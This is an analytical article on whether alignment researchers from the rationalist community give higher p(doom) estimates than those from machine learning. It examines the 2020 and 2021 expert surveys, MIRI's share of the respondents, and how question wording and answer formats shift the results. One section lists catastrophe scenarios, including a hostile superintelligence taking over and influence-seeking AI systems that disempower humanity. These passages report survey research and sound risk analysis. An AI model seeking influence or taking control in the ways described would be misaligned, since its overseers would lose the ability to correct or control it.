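# Do alignment researchers from the rationalist community give higher estimates of AI catastrophe than those from machine learning?

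## Two routes into alignment research and what the surveys ask

AI alignment researchers work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, including systems much more capable than the people overseeing them. Many of them believe failure could end in catastrophe for humanity, and a fair number estimate the probability of that, informally called p(doom). The term has no fixed definition. Some people use it for human extinction this century and others for any permanent loss of control over the future, but their estimates are reported together.

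Researchers have come to alignment by two main routes. One is through the rationalist community, which formed around LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason more accurately. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI when few academics did. People on this route enter the field through LessWrong, related writing and workshops, or organisations in that circle such as MIRI. The other route is through machine learning, where researchers start out working on programs that learn from data, in a university or company laboratory, and later turn to alignment.

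Effective altruism is connected to both. It is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of them concluded that reducing risk from AI was a good use of a career. Its student groups and its careers charity, 80,000 Hours, have sent both LessWrong readers and people who had never read the site into alignment.

Yudkowsky is among the field's best-known pessimists, so one might suspect that people who entered by the rationalist route give higher probabilities of catastrophe. If they do, part of the disagreement about AI risk may come from where people started as well as from what they have learned since, though this wouldn't show which group is closer to the truth.

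### How people came to the field

Eli Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) and its accompanying posts give the fullest record of how people came to alignment research. Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much of the field. It invited 242 people who worked on, or were considering working on, what it saw as priorities for the long-term future, mostly risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, and building up the communities concerned with them. Of these, 217 replied. The survey took perhaps three hours, and respondents received a $200 honorarium.

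Respondents wrote out their "origin story", and Rose sorted the answers by hand according to where each person first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, including rationalist ones. About 15% of people needed more than one tag because they had encountered several sources at around the same time or could not say which came first. Open Philanthropy reports that 13 of the 217 described finding two clusters of ideas independently, often rationality and effective altruism, and only later discovering the connection. Nobody had asked them about this, and Rose guesses that the true share is much higher.

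The evidence so far shows overlap between rationalism and effective altruism. The evidence on machine learning is less direct. In Rose's figures, 68% of respondents had studied a science, engineering or computing subject and 39% held or were working towards a doctorate, which at least rules out a split between self-taught forum readers and trained scientists. When respondents rated what had most helped them do good, the works of Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the ethicist Peter Singer all came out near the top. Rose puts OpenAI in a second tier, with LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs rationalist workshops, mainly because OpenAI employed some of the respondents. The published totals do not show how many individuals credited both a laboratory and a rationalist source, so they are stronger evidence that the group included people from both backgrounds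 than that individual respondents had both.

Some programmes are designed to span both routes. MIRI and CFAR jointly ran the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops, and Open Philanthropy split the credit for them evenly between the two organisations. A machine-learning engineer who took up alignment after such a workshop could reasonably be counted under either route.

Sorting people by route takes judgement, even with their full life stories. Suppose someone reads *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, because a friend mentioned it, and then spends months on LessWrong. Rose would credit the book and leave out the friend, while admitting that the distinction may be ill-advised. People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In a sample of 50 respondents that Rose checked closely, about 20% named some organisation, piece of writing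 or forum among the most important factors in their lives, but ranked a different one above it when choosing from a prepared list. Respondents had typically heard of these ideas two to four years before coming to the attention of the funder's advisers, which is long enough to start a doctorate in machine learning. Someone who read LessWrong at 19 and moved to alignment from a machine-learning laboratory at 25 could truthfully name either as their route into the field.

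The survey probably overstates how mixed the whole field is. The advisers who proposed names looked for people who would not find a long personal questionnaire odd, because they were familiar with effective altruism and related communities or close to someone in them. A machine-learning researcher who had moved into alignment without such contacts was unlikely to be invited. The pool also included biosecurity and policy people who do no alignment research.

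Training programmes are a second source of evidence, closer to the research itself. MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety, took 63 scholars from 429 applicants in the winter of 2023–24. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes the ideal applicant as having the equivalent of a course in alignment, postgraduate-level experience of technical research, and a wish to reduce catastrophic risk, so MATS was looking for people who already had something of both backgrounds. Of those admitted, 28% held a doctorate or were in a doctoral programme. When asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. MATS still tells applicants that they should know the main models of AI risk before they apply, so a newcomer from industry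 who gets in has usually read the arguments for catastrophe already.

The distinction is still meaningful, because some alignment researchers plainly came from MIRI's circle and others from neural-network research. But a survey that forced everyone into one group or the other would misdescribe many of them, and any difference between the groups would then be hard to interpret.

### What counts as a catastrophe

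Surveys of p(doom) cover different events. The narrowest is extinction, in which everyone dies. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Existential catastrophe, a term from philosophy, includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A researcher who gives 5% to extinction and another 15% to humans living comfortably with no control over their future will, with the same beliefs, answer 5% to a survey about extinction and 20% to one that covers both outcomes.

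The time span a question covers matters just as much. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2050, and a 20% chance that it brings catastrophe whenever it arrives. This person should put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at about 10%, and the chance of catastrophe ever at close to 20%. Forecasts of arrival dates can also change quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Such a shift could raise estimates of catastrophe by a fixed date even if nobody had come to think AI more dangerous.

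Some questions also name a cause. The first question of a May 2021 survey of safety researchers, quoted in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, was about the chance that too little technical AI safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. That excludes a dictator who uses perfectly obedient AI to hold power permanently, and any disaster that more technical research could not have prevented. Such differences in framing can change a person's estimate. One reader, who posted a guess at the results before they came out, had earlier put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 10%, on the condition that transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) is built and deployed. For the 2021 question, which specified the cause and had no such condition, the same reader's answer was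 about 4%.

Small changes in wording can greatly change people's forecasts of the same event. Grace and colleagues randomly split their sample, asking half for the probability of a milestone by a set year and the other half for the year by which it would reach a set probability. For human-level performance at all tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first form and 17 years away with the second. These are forecasts of dates rather than disasters, but there is little reason to expect answers to the vaguer questions about catastrophe to be steadier. A gap of a few percentage points between two groups who answered differently worded questions is therefore almost no evidence that the groups differ.

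### Why the mean runs above the median

If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%, the median (the middle answer) is 5%. The mean (the sum divided by five) is 20%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried researcher lowered their estimate from 80% to 30%, the mean would halve to 10%, but the median would stay at 5%.

Most answers in p(doom) data tend to be near the bottom of the scale, where there is little room to go lower, while a minority are much higher. The reader who guessed at the 2021 results expected this pattern, predicting a mean of 14% and a median of 6%.

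The mean or the median alone can mislead when comparing the two routes. One person can greatly change the mean of a small group. The two versions of the five-person group differ in only one member, yet one mean is twice the other, and several of the relevant surveys have subgroups hardly larger than that. The median can hide a large difference. If four people in a group of ten say 80% and six say 5%, while in another group of ten one says 80% and nine say 5%, both medians are 5%, even though four times as many people in the first group expect disaster. The means are 35% and 12.5%. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median is worse than using either measure for both, because it can show a large gap between groups that gave identical answers.

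### The comparison nobody seems to have made

To answer the question, surveyors would need to draw their respondents from a single list, such as everyone who had published alignment research in the past three years, whether on forums or at conferences. They would ask everyone the same question about catastrophe, specifying the outcome and the time span. They would also ask how each person came to the field, allowing "both" as an answer, and preferably after the person had given a probability, so that thinking about their community did not influence the estimate. They would then report the spread of answers for each route and how many people had declined to reply. Such a survey would show whether a gap exists, but could not by itself show that the route caused it, because people choose their routes partly based on what they already believe.

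A search for a published survey of this kind turned up none. Open Philanthropy's comes closest on the side of biography, but its posts on first contact, influences and background give no probabilities of catastrophe. The surveys that do have probabilities lack the entry route. What they offer is a stand-in, some recorded trait that goes along with the route to an unknown degree:

- Employer. The May 2021 survey let respondents name their organisation, and *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* includes MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and university centres among the affiliations. An employer shows where someone works now, however, and a long-time LessWrong reader on OpenAI's staff counts as OpenAI.

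- Publication venue. Grace and colleagues drew their 2,778 respondents from authors at six leading AI venues, which looks like a clean sample of the machine-learning side. But people steeped in safety ideas publish there too. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the commonest kind of publication among alumni was a LessWrong post, at 45%, while *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that 75% of a later group had put out results in some form and that 57% of those had work accepted at a conference.

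- Recruitment channel, meaning the place where surveyors found their respondents. A notice on LessWrong reaches people who read LessWrong today, including machine-learning researchers who found the site long after they had started on alignment. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* describes one such survey, for an introductory course on AI safety, which drew a broad range of people although its organisers announced it on LessWrong.

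- Familiarity with safety concepts. When the researcher Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to the same analysis, so familiarity does separate safety circles from the rest of machine learning. Inside alignment research it separates very little, since people there learn the vocabulary whichever way they came in. And someone who is already worried about AI has more reason to go and learn it.

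## The May 2021 survey: MIRI staff and other safety researchers

Estimates differ very widely by employer, one of the stand-ins for entry route. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in May 2021 and released their answers in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe at 80% on average, while the 22 who named another organisation averaged about 28%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap is between MIRI and other safety organisations, so it is much weaker evidence about people who entered by the rationalist route and now work elsewhere.

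### The argument that led to the survey

In April 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* for Open Philanthropy. He put the chance that AI systems would gain power against their makers' wishes and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger replied that this amounted to 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen, which he thought was far too confident. He also complained more generally that effective altruists tended to publish low numbers for AI risk.

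As evidence, he quoted a claim he had made in 2017 after private correspondence with researchers. The claim was about AI safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, the AI company DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. He had written that at least 80% of them would think there was a more than 10% chance that their field would fail to solve some technical safety problem and that the future would permanently lose much of its value as a result.

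Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, offered to bet against this the same day. Carlsmith replied that the claim did not fit well with what he knew of researchers outside MIRI, and that these organisations had strong selection effects anyway. Bensinger and Shah continued the discussion by email, and the survey opened on 3 May, three days after Shah's offer.

### The questions and the respondents

Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked a contact at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to pass it on to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. The total is approximate because CHAI's contact gave a number from memory, and OpenAI's contact posted the survey in an 85-person channel, telling people to reply only if they fitted the description.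 By 26 May, 44 people had replied, or about 38%.

Naming an employer was optional. Five people named MIRI, 22 named OpenAI, FHI, CHAI (or Berkeley) or Open Philanthropy, and nobody named DeepMind. The other 17 left the field blank.

Both questions were about a future drastically less valuable than it might have been. The cause was too little technical safety work in the research question, and AI systems not doing "what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the misalignment question. Neither question had a deadline or was conditional on anyone building very powerful AI.

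A note explained the question about technical research with a thought experiment in which ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, could spend 200 subjective years on technical safety well before AI reached human level. Respondents were to estimate how likely it is that our future turns out drastically worse than the future of that world. Someone who expects researchers to find good solutions but companies to ignore them should give a low answer to this question and a high one to the misalignment question. One respondent gave 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but that many other things needed a major effort too.

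The misalignment question is closer to what people usually mean by p(doom), but respondents interpreted it differently. One answered 50%, which included futures in which nobody ever develops AI advanced enough to bring about the best outcomes, but said the answer was more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the wording literally. Since one person's answer could change this much depending on how they read the question, a ten-point gap between two organisations would mean little.

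Bensinger also didn't specify how great a loss counts as "drastic". In the discussion afterwards, he said he would include a permanent loss of 10% of the future's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for cases where most of that potential is lost. The threshold respondents had in mind could greatly affect their estimates if they expected partial losses, but would matter little if they expected misaligned AI to destroy nearly everything.

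### Answers by organisation

The mean answer was about 30% to the research question and 40% to the misalignment question, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Individual answers varied widely, with one respondent answering about 2% to both questions and another answering 98% and 96%.

Bensinger posted averages for each organisation in comments on the EA Forum, an effective altruist discussion site, including some under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. The comments omit the research figure for people who named no employer, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

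| Employer named | People | Research question, mean | Misalignment question, mean | Misalignment question, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| CHAI or Berkeley | – | 39% | 39% | – |
| Open Philanthropy | – | 16% | 35% | – |
| FHI | – | 19% | 27% | – |
| OpenAI | – | 13% | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI | 22 | 19% | 27.8% | 26% |
| None | 16 | about 33% | 44.6% | 35% |
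| Everyone | 43 | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The table has 43 people because one person, who named no employer, answered with ranges. The group averages for the misalignment question reproduce the overall mean:

(5 × 0.8 + 22 × 0.278 + 16 × 0.446) / 43 ≈ 0.40

Without the five MIRI respondents it falls to about 0.35:

(22 × 0.278 + 16 × 0.446) / 38 ≈ 0.35

So respondents who said they worked at MIRI account for about five of the 40 percentage points. The other respondents still gave, on average, a one-in-three chance of a drastically worse future.

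The 16 people whose employer is unknown are a problem for any comparison, because they make up more than a third of the sample and their average is well above that of the other non-MIRI respondents. Some may have worked at MIRI. If five of them did, and averaged 80% like the respondents who said they worked there, the other 11 would average about 29%, almost the same as people at the other organisations. The high answers may instead have come from people who had recently left OpenAI. Some of them were setting up what became the AI company Anthropic, and may have had no employer they wanted to name. The pessimists in this group would then have come from a machine-learning laboratory, which is the reverse of what the rationalist explanation predicts.

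### Could the gap be an accident?

The MIRI group has only five people, but their mean and median narrow the range of possible answers. With a mean of 80% and a median of 70%, none of the five can have answered below 60%, and the top two answers must average at least 95%. The mean and median for the 22 people at other organisations allow at most eight answers of 60% or more. Even with eight, only 13 of the 27 people with a known employer would have answered that high, and five people picked at random from the 27 would all come from those 13 less than 2% of the time.

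Non-response is a more serious worry because, as Bensinger warned, people's views might have affected whether they replied. He also noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities left many more substantive comments, which may mean that worried people were more interested in the survey. As a check, he compared MIRI's share of recipients (17 of 117, about 15%) with its share of respondents who named an employer (5 of 27, about 19%). The difference is small, but including the respondents who named no employer could change it.

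Missing data from MIRI staff probably doesn't explain the gap. Twelve of the 17 MIRI recipients either did not reply or did not name their employer. Those twelve would have to average about 6% to bring MIRI's overall average down to 28% and close the gap, which is hard to believe of people who had chosen to work there. Much less is known about the other organisations, where most of the roughly 100 recipients either did not reply or did not say where they worked. If those recipients were less worried than their colleagues, the true gap is wider than the published one.

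### A surveyor from MIRI

Respondents knew that Bensinger was running the survey, and he raised three possible effects on their answers: some people may have been anchored by the forum argument, some may have wanted to please a surveyor known to think AI risk was high, and his job at MIRI may have made a difference. He could see respondents' names, though he removed them before publishing the data. A MIRI employee who answered 10% would therefore have been telling a colleague that they disagreed with much of the staff.

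There is some reason to think these effects raised everyone's answers, because *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and Schuett, 2021) covered several of the same organisations and got lower figures. But they would have widened the gap between MIRI and the others only if the pressure was stronger on MIRI staff. That is plausible, since they worked with Bensinger, but nobody has measured it. Anchoring could also have lowered answers, because anyone who followed the argument had seen Carlsmith's 5% as well as Bensinger's objections to it.

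Bensinger originally complained about pressure to give low numbers. One of his examples was 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. Another was Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10%", giving a lower bound but no upper bound. In the discussion of the survey results, Bensinger suggested that a person who calls a strange new risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. People may also keep quiet because they fear starting a panic.

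One researcher in the same discussion had experienced this. When talking to people who might be put off, they had twice unintentionally given lower estimates than usual of how soon transformative AI would arrive. They had also felt uneasy about answering 65% in an earlier survey of researchers when they expected respected colleagues to say 10%, but they gave that answer anyway.

Another reader pointed out that if people understate their fears in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than signed estimates. But three earlier anonymous surveys, which asked somewhat similar questions, had produced lower averages than Bensinger's. Reluctance to admit fears in public could not explain why his results were so high compared with those.

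Part of the difference between organisations could come from what people are willing to write down. Giving an estimate of 80% is presumably easier at MIRI, where colleagues say the same, than at a commercial laboratory that is building the technology. I doubt this explains most of the difference.

Underreporting could explain the whole gap only if people at the other organisations believed something near 80% but wrote 28%, even though they knew the surveyor would welcome a high answer.

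### What Bensinger and forum readers expected

The survey did not support Bensinger's 2017 claim. Of the 19 respondents who named one of the five organisations the claim covered and did technical safety or strategy research, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% to the research question, well short of the claimed 80%. Among those who did technical safety research, the figure was 10 of 15 (67%). Bensinger thought the field had probably shifted since 2017, but he also took the result as evidence against his original claim and said he should have hedged more when repeating it.

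At least two of the eight respondents who did not go above 10% had answered exactly 10%. His prediction would have held for at least 13 of the 19 respondents (68%) if it had been about "10% or more", which is still fewer than he predicted. If all five MIRI respondents were among the 11 who went above 10%, as their high answers make likely, only six of the other 14 researchers did. Carlsmith seems to have had the better picture of opinion outside MIRI on this question.

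Bensinger's *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) reported that 91% of respondents to the same survey answered the misalignment question with a double-digit probability. Seen separately, this figure and the 58% give very different impressions of what safety researchers believed in 2021, but they are compatible. The 91% concerns a broader question, counts answers of exactly 10%, and includes people whom the 2017 claim left out.

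Before Bensinger released the results, two forum readers made separate guesses for MIRI. One expected MIRI staff to average 40% on the research question and everyone else 7%. The actual figures were 70% and 19%. On the misalignment question, the other reader guessed 60% for MIRI, 18% for CHAI, 15% for OpenAI, 11% for FHI and 8% for Open Philanthropy.

All of these guesses were too low, by 6 points for OpenAI and by 27 for Open Philanthropy. But the second reader expected MIRI to be 42 points above CHAI, the next highest, and the actual difference was 41. MIRI's pessimism was evidently well known in 2021, and people deciding whether to work there would have known about it.

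### From MIRI to the rationalist route

MIRI is the natural employer to use as a stand-in for the rationalist route, but the 22 respondents at other organisations were not a sample of machine-learning researchers. They worked on long-term AI topics, and some had surely come to the subject through LessWrong or Yudkowsky's writing, given how often people in the field reported such influences in Open Philanthropy's survey.

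Suppose that coming to alignment through the rationalist community was enough by itself to lead people to answer 80%, wherever they worked. Then at most seven of the 22 could have come that way. Even if everyone else had answered zero, an eighth would have pushed the group's average above 27.8%. If the others gave more realistic answers, the limit would be lower. So either very few people at these organisations came through the rationalist community, or something else also contributed to the answers at MIRI.

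The order of the other organisations doesn't support the rationalist explanation either. CHAI, a university AI research centre, came second at 39%. FHI respondents averaged 27%. Nick Bostrom worked there, and his books and papers, like Yudkowsky's, drew many people into the field. OpenAI, the only machine-learning company in the table, was lowest at 21%, as the rationalist explanation would predict. With 22 people spread over four organisations, though, one or two unusual respondents could change the order.

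Some respondents who did not name MIRI as their employer also gave very high estimates. In a later discussion, Bensinger counted the answers of the 27 respondents who had done a lot of technical safety research, a different set from the 27 who named an employer. Three gave more than 80% to at least one question, and at least two of them worked at MIRI. Nine gave at least 66%, and at least four of those had not named MIRI. The answers above 80% fit the idea of a MIRI view fairly well, but those between 66% and 80% were more widely spread.

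The route into the field could still affect researchers' estimates. If, for example, eight of the 22 had come through the rationalist community and averaged 45%, while the other 14 averaged 18%, the route would make a large difference even outside MIRI. If those eight averaged 15% and the others 35%, rationalists outside MIRI would be the less worried group. Both cases give an overall average of about 28%, so the published figures fit either one.

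The gap may also have to do with MIRI itself. MIRI has long argued that advanced AI is likely to go very badly by default, so people who find that argument convincing have more reason to apply, and MIRI has more reason to hire them. Once there, they work with colleagues who agree. Someone who read the same essays on LessWrong but thought the risk was 10% would have had good reasons to work elsewhere, and this survey would then have counted them among the other safety researchers.

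One commenter on a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders listed "the MIRI cluster" as an intellectual group separate from the one around effective altruism and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Many people with a rationalist background work in that second group. If the commenter is right, comparing MIRI with everyone else measures the difference between two schools of thought about AI risk that both include rationalists.

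## The August 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers

Nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke and colleagues asked a similar group a similar question, and the median answer was only 10%. Just one of their respondents named MIRI as an employer. Comparing the two surveys gives a rough test of how much a survey's overall estimate depends on how many MIRI staff reply. The near-absence of MIRI staff from the earlier survey may explain more than half of the difference between the means, but much less of the difference between the medians.

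### Who replied, and what they were estimating

Clarke and colleagues invited 135 people and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%, compared with 38% for Bensinger's survey. They wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views on existential risk from AI, whatever their speciality. Their list included MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but also groups that work mainly on policy or on catastrophic risks in general, a few small institutes, and Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. It did not include OpenAI or DeepMind.

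Only 43 of the 75 respondents gave an employer, and the published results do not break down the overall estimate by organisation. Clarke and colleagues released only a summary, in June 2021, which mostly covered how a catastrophe might happen. The overall probabilities come from a comment Clarke left under Bensinger's results a few days before the summary.

Clarke and colleagues used the usual definition of existential catastrophe and counted one as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes a war that would not have happened without AI, and a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they permanently fall short of what was possible.

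One reader noticed that it also seemed to cover a nuclear war in a world that had never built human-level AI, if such an AI would have prevented the war. The surveyors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear. They guessed that few respondents had thought of them, but one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

### A median of 10%

| Question | Mean | Median |
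|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 23% | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe due to AI if longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists did no further work on AI safety and governance | 32% | 25% |

The blogger Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

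The survey's 50-year period ends in 2070, the date used in Carlsmith's report. Bensinger thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low, but at least half of the survey's respondents had already given 5% or less for the same period, and their question covered more kinds of disaster than Carlsmith's.

A minority of high answers pulled up the mean. If all 75 people answered the first question, the lower 38 gave at most 10% each, and the other 37 must have averaged at least 36%:

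(75 × 0.23 − 38 × 0.10) / 37 ≈ 0.36

High estimates were therefore fairly common outside MIRI, unless many of its staff were among the 32 people who named no employer.

The last row of the table is about a world that is the same as ours except that three communities stop contributing. One of them, the longtermists, think that the effects of our actions on the far future matter a great deal morally. Without the three communities' work, the mean estimate rises by nine percentage points and the median by 15. The mean may rise less partly because people who already expect catastrophe can't raise their estimates much.

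This matters when comparing entry routes because p(doom) combines a view of the technology with a view of how well people will deal with it. Suppose two researchers both think there would be a 30% chance of catastrophe without further work. One expects the work to succeed and answers 10%, while the other expects little from it and answers 28%. If a survey asked only the first question, they would appear to disagree about how dangerous AI is. The published figures don't show whether rationalists and machine-learning researchers differ in how much they expect the work to help, and the question treats the three communities as one. Many respondents also had a personal stake in the answer, since giving the same number with and without the work would have meant that their own careers made no difference.

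### Disagreement about how it would happen

Most of the published results concern a different question. Respondents supposed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and estimated the probability that it had come about in each of these ways:

- "Superintelligence". A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world. The name is the title of Bostrom's 2014 book.

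- Influence-seeking. Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.

- Easy-to-measure goals. AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence. In Alexander's example, an AI told to reduce the crime rate makes it as hard as possible to report a crime.

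- War. People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic, or would not have happened, without AI.

- Misuse. Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.

- Something else.

The second and third scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%.

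Respondents disagreed a lot, even though those medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The average distance from the mean answer was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario. Most respondents were also unsure of their own answers. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

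Clarke found only weak correlations between respondents' views of different scenarios. If the rationalist and machine-learning routes had produced two schools with different pictures of the disaster, one might expect people who favoured one scenario to favour or reject certain others. He noted that respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which could have hidden stronger correlations. The sample also included so few known MIRI staff that it could have missed most of the rationalist school.

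Alexander saw a slight tendency for policy people to worry more about war and misuse, and for technical people to worry more about unsolved technical problems. He estimated the difference from the graphs at roughly 10% versus 15%. This difference concerns which catastrophe people expect, and is weak evidence of how likely they think one is.

Alexander recalled a larger difference in the overall probability from a 2012–2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and people in ordinary technical AI research put it at around 7%. But he warned that the least speculative people may have thought the subject stupid and not replied. Neither group consisted of alignment researchers, so this gap is only loosely related to the one between alignment researchers from the rationalist community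 and those from machine learning.

### How much did MIRI's share matter?

Bensinger's misalignment question, which had a mean answer of 40% and a median of 30%, is the closer match to Clarke's overall question. Clarke pointed out that his question did not require any particular cause, so it was broader and should, if anything, have produced higher answers.

The median respondent in Clarke's survey put 50% of the probability on the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI systems take control. Halving the overall figures gives a mean of about 12% and a median of 5% for misalignment. This adjustment is crude, since respondents with high overall estimates may have put more than half on those scenarios, and some of the "something else" answers may also have involved misalignment. But it suggests that the gap between the surveys is larger than the headline figures show.

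Clarke offered MIRI's share of respondents as part of the explanation. MIRI staff were about 2% of the people who named an employer in his survey (1 of 43), against 19% in Bensinger's. Bensinger's figures make it possible to estimate the effect. The mean for everyone in his survey who named an employer was:

(5 × 0.8 + 22 × 0.278) / 27 ≈ 0.375

With MIRI's share set to 1 in 43 and everything else unchanged, it would have been:

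(1 × 0.8 + 42 × 0.278) / 43 ≈ 0.290

The mean falls by about 0.085. The gap between 0.375 and Clarke's 0.23 is 0.145, so MIRI's share accounts for nearly three-fifths of it.

This calculation leaves out the people in Bensinger's survey who named no employer, and the result depends heavily on where they worked. With them included, his mean is 0.40 and the gap is 0.17. If none of them worked at MIRI, the same reweighting lowers his mean to about 0.36, which closes a quarter of the gap. If five of them did, and also averaged 80%, it lowers the mean to about 0.29, which closes nearly two-thirds. Clarke's survey has the same problem, with 32 people whose employers are unknown.

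Bensinger replied that his other respondents were still surprisingly pessimistic. Those who named an employer other than MIRI had a median of 26%, against 10% for everyone in Clarke's survey. The medians still differ by 16 points without the known MIRI employees, so on this measure MIRI's share of Bensinger's sample cannot be the main explanation for the gap.

Chance could account for some of the remaining difference, at least in the means. If the answers of those 22 people had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of a random group that size would typically be off by about four points, so the six-point gap between 0.29 and 0.23 would be unremarkable. The difference in medians is harder to explain by chance, because the median was 10% in Clarke's survey and about 26% among the 22 people in Bensinger's.

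### Other organisations

Bensinger had expected the rest of the invitation lists to matter more than MIRI. He thought Clarke's list had fewer AI researchers and more groups mainly concerned with something other than very advanced AI.

He guessed that his own sample had more people who worked on alignment but had not thought much about forecasting the risk. Clarke's sample might have had more people who had spent a day carefully working out an estimate but worked mainly in biosecurity or another field. If he was right, part of the gap reflects a difference between alignment specialists and people with broader interests, and both groups could include rationalists.

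OpenAI's current staff do not help to explain why Bensinger's result was higher than Clarke's. They gave the lowest average estimate of any named employer's staff in Bensinger's survey, so leaving them out, as Clarke did, would have widened the gap. Former OpenAI staff might have raised Bensinger's result.

### Wording and the list of answers

The two surveys also described the outcome differently. Bensinger asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and Clarke asked about an "existential catastrophe". Clarke thought the two phrases meant nearly the same thing but that Bensinger's sounded more likely. He also suspected that some of his respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, since people often skip clarifications. Those respondents would have given lower answers.

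*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported the wording effect that Grace and colleagues found in forecasts of human-level AI. It compared the same two ways of asking, and the answers differed on every forecasting question and in the pilot studies. Grace and colleagues think such effects are more likely when a question is complex, and a question about the whole future of humanity is among the most complex a survey can ask.

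Bensinger was particularly struck by the answer format in Clarke's survey. He had asked his own respondents for a probability, while Clarke's had to choose from a list of 33 options running from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that respondents would take so many low options as a sign that low answers were normal. The middle option was 20%, so a respondent with no firm opinion who chose something near the middle would have given a fairly low estimate.

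The low numbers also came first. Bensinger had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see anything as high as 65%, though he doubted the order had much effect.

Rounding to the listed options would hardly change the averages, so if the list lowered the results, it did so by influencing what people thought. Someone who believed 97% had to choose 95% or 100%, which changed their answer by at most three points. Someone who chose 0.1% because it was listed, but would otherwise have written 1%, lowered the mean of 75 people by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

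Surveys of the general public show that the form of an answer can greatly change estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, and their median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of events with known probabilities, many of them very unlikely, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

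The follow-up changed two things, so either the examples or the "1 in X" format could have caused the drop. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had considered views already. That seems likely for Clarke's respondents too, since he had looked for people who had formed their own views. But even a small fraction of the effect on the public would be enough to explain the gap between the two surveys. Testing this would have required giving half of a single sample Clarke's list and the other half a blank box.

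Bensinger also mentioned that his survey was much shorter, which might have attracted people who were busier or less interested in the subject. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the estimates, though people with little interest in AI risk would presumably give lower ones.

### Moving away from the "Superintelligence" scenario

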